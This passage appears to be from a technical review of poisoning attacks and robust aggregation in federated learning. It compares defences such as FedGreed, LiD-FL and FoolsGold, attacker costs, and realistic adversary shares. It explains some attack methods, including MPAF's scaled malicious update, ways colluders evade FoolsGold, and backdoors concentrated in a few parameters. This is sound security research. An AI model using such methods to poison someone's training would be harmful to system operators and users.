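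The adversaries in these tests acted independently. If they colluded, one could protect the others. Suppose five honest models have losses of about 0.6, four adversaries submit models with a loss of 2, and a fifth adversary submits a useless model with a loss of 1,000. The clustering puts the fifth adversary in the high group and everyone else in the low group, so the server averages the four other adversarial models with the honest ones.

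*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) uses a procedure that this trick would not defeat. The server ranks the models by their loss, starts with the best, and keeps adding the next model to the average as long as this lowers the average's loss. The result is at least as good on the trusted data as the best honest client's model.

The largest share of adversaries tested was eight out of ten. The adversaries either flipped their labels or added noise to their updates, again without colluding. Each figure is the mean percent accuracy over the attacked rounds.

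| Dataset | Clients' data | No attack | Flipped labels | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mildly skewed | 98.3 | 96.8 | 96.9 |
| MNIST | Strongly skewed | 97.7 | 67.9 | 14.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Mildly skewed | 88.7 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Strongly skewed | 83.0 | 52.3 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mildly skewed | 64.0 | 52.5 | 32.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Strongly skewed | 50.6 | 17.4 | 10.2 |

The defence thus tolerated a large majority of adversaries on the easier tasks when the clients' data did not differ too much. With strongly skewed data, it could fail against a minority. When three of ten clients added noise on Fashion-MNIST, FedGreed reached 19% accuracy, compared with 65% for the median and 80% for Multi-Krum with the correct f. *FedGreed* attributes this to clients with very one-sided data, which make little progress on the server's balanced data, so their models may score no better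 than an adversary's.

The trusted data in the *FedGreed* experiments were half of each benchmark's test set, or 5,000 labelled images. An average client had about as many images, and they came from the same source. A server could train a reasonable model on the trusted data alone, but neither of these two studies reports how good that model would be. This comparison matters when eight of ten clients are adversaries, because federated training then adds only the data of two honest clients.

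Few operators would have such good data. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2025) object in *LiD-FL* that a representative set is hard to collect, and that trusted data are unavailable in privacy-sensitive applications, which are the main reason for using federated learning. If the server's data represent only the majority of users, the model from a client who writes in another language will have a high loss and be excluded, much as under Krum. An adversary could also rank first with a backdoored model that does well on ordinary images.

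### A list of models

Liu and colleagues avoid trusted data by giving up on a single global model. The server maintains a list of q models and aims to ensure that at least one of them is good. In each round:

1. The server picks a model from the list at random and sends it to one randomly chosen client, who trains it and returns an update.
2. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
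3. Every client votes for one model. Honest clients vote for the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

The list must be long enough for the honest clients' votes to keep their favourite on it, so its length, q, must be at least 1/h, rounded down, where h is the share of honest clients. With 14 honest clients among 35, h is 0.4 and q is 2. The three candidates share 35 votes, so the least popular has at most 11. If the honest clients agree, their favourite has at least 14 votes and stays on the list, however the 21 adversaries vote.

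The server therefore still needs a lower limit on the share of honest clients. If the server keeps two models but only seven of the 35 clients are honest, the 28 adversaries can give 14 votes to each of two poisoned models, and it deletes the good one.

More adversaries also slow down training. A round is sure to help only if the server picks the best model in the list and an honest client to train it. The probability of this is at least h/q, which is one in five with 60% adversaries and q = 2, but one in 25 with 80% adversaries and q = 5. Only one client trains per round, so the system also loses most of the benefit of having many clients. Liu and colleagues report from a preliminary experiment that robust aggregation rules can improve this step.

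The convergence proof covers simple (strongly convex) losses and identically distributed data, and assumes that each client's validation is accurate with some probability. For 35 clients and 60% adversaries, the theorem guarantees little. Even if validation is nearly perfect, the bound allows a 0.9% chance per round that the vote removes a clearly superior model, and these chances add up to more than one after about 106 rounds. The proof also seems to omit a square in one step, and restoring it would raise the chance allowed per round to 46%.

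The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues tested their defence with up to 80% of participants adversarial, and their main results are for 60%. On a 62-class set of handwritten letters and digits, a small neural network trained with the defence reached 71% to 73% accuracy under six attacks, while accuracy with the median or plain averaging never exceeded 34%. When the adversaries spread their votes randomly over the worse models, the defence's lowest accuracy fell to 60%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy exceeded 50% under five of the six attacks.

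These accuracies are for the best model in the final list, which someone still has to identify. Liu and colleagues suggest that each client test the models on its own data and use whichever it prefers. That could work for a keyboard that predicts the next word on each phone. It would help less if a company wants to publish one model, because the server has no data to test the models on and most of the votes come from adversaries. Clients with unusual data might also prefer different models, and few would be likely to notice a backdoor.

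### Limiting the harm of a bad round

Random sampling will occasionally produce a round with an adversarial majority, even if most clients are honest. In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023), Malinovsky and colleagues limit what adversaries can do in these rounds, so the server does not have to sample more clients to avoid such rounds.

The server keeps a running estimate of the gradient. In an ordinary round, each sampled client computes its gradient at the new model and at the previous one, and sends the difference. The server clips these differences, shortening any that are longer than a limit λ to length λ. It then combines them and adds the result to its estimate. An average of the clipped differences cannot be longer than λ, so it moves the estimate by at most λ even if every sampled client is an adversary.

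The limit λ depends on how far the model moved in the last step. Honest gradients change little between two nearby models, so clipping need not distort them much. Adversaries also have less influence as the steps become smaller.

An error from a bad round stays in the running estimate until the server recomputes the estimate from scratch. The server does this in occasional rounds with many more clients, most of which must be honest. Allouah and colleagues object to these rounds, which would be easier to arrange in a hospital network than among phones that are mostly offline.

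## Where colluding adversaries come from and how many are plausible

An attacker can take over devices that already take part in training or register new ones. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, call the former compromised clients and the latter fake clients. Security researchers also call fake clients Sybils, a general term for false identities that one person controls. (The word isn't always used so narrowly. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, apply it to colluding compromised devices too.)

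An attacker would have to compromise 26 clients or add 51 fake ones to get a majority in the 50-client system, because fake clients add to the total while compromised ones replace honest clients. Adding 51 fake clients may still be easier than compromising 26 existing ones.

### What an adversary costs

Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that one computer can run many copies of an Android emulator, each posing as a separate phone. To compromise a real phone, an attacker has to get malware past its protection or pay someone who already controls it.

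Mozaffari and colleagues compare the costs of compromised and fake clients by assuming that access to a hijacked camera or router costs $1 and that 1% of these devices run the target application. An attacker who wants 100 compromised clients must then buy access to 10,000 devices for $10,000. An attacker who wants 100 fake clients can use any 100 devices, which cost $100.

Fake clients have no genuine data, which makes it harder for them to imitate honest updates. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to the fake clients. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with about 1,000 genuine clients, sampling 25 clients per round and aggregating updates with the coordinate-wise median. With 20% adversaries, the results were as follows.

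| Compromised clients | Fake clients | Assumed cost | Highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 251 | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 | 249 | $250 | 13.3% |
| 3 | 247 | $300 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 244 | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 | 0 | $20,000 | 10.6% |

One compromised client was enough to produce most of the extra damage, even though it had no images from three of the ten classes. But the purely fake clients also used a simpler attack, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

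Registration checks can make fake clients much more expensive. Device attestation requires a phone to prove to the server that it is a genuine device running unmodified software. If the check works, emulators fail it and the attacker needs real phones, which Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) price at about $25 each in *Back to the Drawing Board*. At these prices, 1,000 adversaries would cost $1,000 as fake clients on hijacked devices, $25,000 as purchased phones and $100,000 as compromised clients with the right application. The attacker may also need engineers to keep the malicious code compatible with the app, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that such a team could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead.

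Attestation does not verify the training data. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, point out that trusted code on secure hardware still computes a poisoned update if its owner feeds it false data. This attack is called *data poisoning*. Attestation is better suited to preventing *model poisoning*, in which the attacker changes the update directly.

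### What coordination adds

A thousand phones that collude are more dangerous than a thousand faulty ones, because independent errors partly cancel. Jiang and colleagues studied clients that add random Laplace noise to their updates for privacy, and had the adversaries add too much of it. In one version, the colluders all give their noise the same sign. If 100 adversaries each add noise with an average size of 1 to a parameter, the total is typically about 14 in size when the signs are independent, but about 100 when they agree.

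Jiang and colleagues attack Krum by having the adversaries send identical updates, which lowers the updates' scores. Colluders can also divide an attack so that their updates differ. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* describes a distributed backdoor attack in which each adversary trains the model on a different part of the trigger, and the complete trigger activates the backdoor. A later version, FCBA, also trains on combinations of the parts, which makes the backdoor last longer.

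Adversaries can coordinate even if the server never samples two of them in the same round. Cao and Gong's attack, MPAF, has the attacker choose a useless model G′, for example one with random parameters. Every fake client that the server samples then sends

u = λ(G′ − G_t)

where G_t is the current global model and λ is a large number, one million by default. The clients only have to agree on G′ once. Each of them then pulls the global model towards the same place, whichever round it appears in.

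Simpler attacks that sent random noise or reversed the previous global update did little damage against robust rules. Cao and Gong suspect that their effects cancelled out between rounds. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) measures this cancellation in existing attacks. Its attack, PoisonedFL, keeps malicious updates consistent across rounds and adjusts their size during training. It needs no information from genuine clients, so fake clients can carry it out.

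However, adversaries do not need to coordinate. The uncoordinated attack in *XFED* also became more effective as the number of adversaries grew, when the server sampled only 1% of 10,000 clients per round.

### FoolsGold and the similarity of colluders

Adding colluders usually helps the attacker, but it also gives the server more suspiciously similar updates to find. This is the idea behind FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues designed. It needs no estimate of the number of adversaries and works as follows:

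1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
2. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity of these sums, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Scaling an update does not change it.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, v_i. When assessing client i against a client j with a higher value, it multiplies their similarity by v_i/v_j. This "pardoning" protects honest clients that happen to resemble colluders.
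4. It gives each client a weight, α, of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity, and divides all weights by the largest.
5. It replaces each weight with ln(α/(1 − α)) + 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1. By default, weights below 0.38 become 0 and weights above 0.62 become 1.
6. It multiplies each client's update by its weight and adds the results to the global model.

Suppose that two colluders have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and most honest clients have similarities of 0.1. One honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to the colluders because its data resemble theirs. Each colluder starts with a weight of 0.1, which becomes 0.11 after step 4 and 0 after step 5. Pardoning lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4, and its final weight is 1. Without pardoning, its final weight would be 0.28.

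Fung and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and adversaries that labelled ones as sevens. Under plain averaging, one adversary made the model classify 35.9% of ones as sevens, and two adversaries raised this to 96.2%. Only one honest client had images of ones, so two adversaries outweighed it regardless of what the other nine held.

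FoolsGold blocked this attack even when 990 colluders joined the ten honest clients. Multi-Krum failed once adversaries exceeded about a third of the clients, even though it was given the correct number of adversaries, f. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) also found that FoolsGold resisted Sybils much better than plain averaging did on CIFAR-10.

FoolsGold did worst against a single adversary, the weakness Kim and colleagues point out. In one such test, on network-traffic data, it wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence against small numbers of adversaries. When combined with Multi-Krum at f = 1, it withstood a lone adversary and a group of five colluders attacking at the same time, but each defence failed on its own.

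Two colluders who know about FoolsGold can make their updates less similar by adding the same random noise with opposite signs. The noise cancels when the server sums the updates. The attack worked on the digits when the server compared all parameters. It failed when the server compared only the most important 10%, because much of the noise was in parameters for the black areas around the digits.

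In a more careful attack on FoolsGold, colluders send poisoned updates only while their similarity is below a threshold, and noise otherwise. With a threshold of 0.01, the attack needed at least ten colluders for each honest client with opposing data, whereas slightly more than one is enough under plain averaging. A large enough group can therefore still defeat FoolsGold.

Fung and colleagues tested whether FoolsGold still works when honest clients have similar data. They varied the overlap between clients' data from none to complete, and the attack's success rate stayed below 1%. They explain that training on random batches keeps honest updates different enough from one another. Shejwalkar and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which FoolsGold greatly reduced the model's performance. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* concludes that many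 experiments understate how well FoolsGold works because they use poor training settings for honest clients. Better settings reduced the backdoor accuracy of one attack under FoolsGold by up to 59.9 percentage points.

### The dispute over realistic numbers

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most experiments assume far too many adversaries. They compare the settings of earlier studies of availability attacks with what they consider practical for systems of phones. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control about 250 million phones.

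| Setting | Earlier studies | Practical range |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the system | 50 to 100 | Thousands to billions |
| Clients per round | All | A small fraction |
| Adversaries who poison data | Not separated | At most 0.1% |
| Adversaries who change updates directly | 20% to 50% | At most 0.01% |

They add that an attacker with a much larger share would probably be an insider who could also control the server, and no aggregation rule helps against an attacker who controls the server. They consider model poisoning unlikely in systems of banks or hospitals because the participants have contracts and professionally maintained software.

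The limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of adversaries in deployed systems. A fixed percentage is much cheaper to reach in a small system. At $25 per phone, reaching 0.01% of clients would cost $2.5 million in a system with a billion clients, but $2,500 in a system with a million.

Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested attacks at these limits. Under plain averaging, the accuracies were as follows.

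| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison data | 0.01% change updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

(For FEMNIST, their detailed discussion gives losses of about five points from data poisoning and two from model poisoning, which do not match these figures.) With Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean or a simple limit on the length of each update, the losses were at most one point. Even when 0.1% of clients changed their updates directly, models trained for 5,000 rounds with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean were unharmed, and those trained with the length limit lost less than five points.

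The results for robust rules are more convincing than those for plain averaging. The researchers measured the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, so a model that an adversary ruined in the last round would keep its earlier score. Cao and Gong object that security depends on such cases, because a single compromised client sampled near the end of training can badly damage an undefended model.

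The simulated rounds also had only 25 to 50 clients. If 0.01% of clients are adversaries and the server samples 50 per round, it samples an adversary only about 2.5 times in 500 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention that production systems may sample up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, 39% of rounds would include an adversary, and under plain averaging each of those adversaries could replace the global model. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that sampling more clients strengthens this attack.

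Their conclusions also assume that the operator keeps fake clients out, whereas Cao and Gong assume that it does not. They simulated 1,000 genuine clients and usually added 100 fake ones, which they call 10% although it is 9.1% of all clients. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. With the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients reduced accuracy on Purchase by 32%, and 250 reduced it by 49%, even though the server knew how many fake clients were in each round. Sampling anywhere from 1% to 100% of clients made little difference, as one would expect, since the average share of fake clients in a round stays the same.

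Limiting the length of updates helped less here than in the tests with few compromised clients. On Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean with a length limit reached at most 68% accuracy under attack, compared with 85% without an attack. A stricter limit shortened honest updates too much.

Whether these attacks are realistic depends mainly on whether an attacker can register fake clients. According to Mozaffari and colleagues, large applications such as Gboard and Siri are properly protected against fake clients, but applications built on third-party software may not be.

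Recent experiments still use large shares of adversaries. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested adversary shares of 5% to 20% among 50 clients. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) repeats the criticism that high percentages and fixed participation may misrepresent how well attacks work. It adds that many attacks require extra computation, which delays the malicious update. A server that uses only the first clients to finish might therefore exclude it, though MPAF avoids this problem because it needs only a subtraction and a multiplication.

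### A million clients and 1,000 adversaries

In a hypothetical system of a million clients, 1,000 are adversaries and the server samples 1,000 clients per round. Adversaries make up 0.1% of all clients, which is Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning and ten times their limit for model poisoning.

Rounds have one adversary on average. By the hypergeometric formula, 37% of rounds have none, 37% have exactly one and 26% have two or more. The chance that adversaries make up half of a round is less than one in 10^1,000. If an operator set f to 10, about one round in 100 million would have more than 10 adversaries. Rounds with far more adversaries than average, which are a risk with small samples, are therefore not a practical concern here.

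Without a defence, though, one adversary in a round is enough. The table shows how often this happens in 1,000 rounds.

| Adversaries among a million clients | Clients sampled per round | Rounds with at least one adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 49 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 632 |

With a robust rule, one adversary among 1,000 clients has almost no effect on overall accuracy. It can shift the median by about 0.001 standard deviations, while the median's ordinary noise is about 0.04 standard deviations. The excess loss from a constant shift grows with the square of the shift, so the loss is about 12,000 times smaller than with 10% adversaries.

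A backdoor is a more plausible threat, because the attacker can concentrate on a few parameters and is present often enough to renew the backdoor. An attack occurs every 1.6 rounds on average, compared with about every 20 if the server samples only 50 clients. If the server uses Multi-Krum with f = 10 and averages 990 updates, a lone adversary that knows the honest mean can send an update up to √V away from it in the idealised round used earlier. This moves the average by about a thousandth of √V, which is negligible when spread over a million parameters. But if the adversary concentrates the change in 100 parameters, each shifts by about 0.1 standard deviations of the honest updates, three times the ordinary noise in the average.

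This calculation does not show that 100 parameters are enough for a backdoor, and experimental results are mixed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only eight adversaries among 80,000 clients (0.01%), but they attacked plain averaging. Sun and colleagues used far fewer clients per round and found that backdoors became less successful when adversaries fell below 1%. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only availability attacks, but note that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences.

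In this system, FoolsGold would have almost no update history for most clients, because the server samples each one about once in 1,000 rounds. Comparing only the clients in the current round would not reveal collusion in 58% of attacked rounds, because those rounds include only one malicious client. Comparing updates from different rounds would require storing up to a million of them, and the global model would have changed between those rounds.

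The attacker would need many more clients to attack overall accuracy through the median. It would take about 111,000 fake clients alongside the million genuine ones to make up 10% of an average round, which would shift the median by 0.14 standard deviations. The fake clients would cost $111,000 at $1 each, or about $2.8 million if attestation forced the attacker to buy phones.
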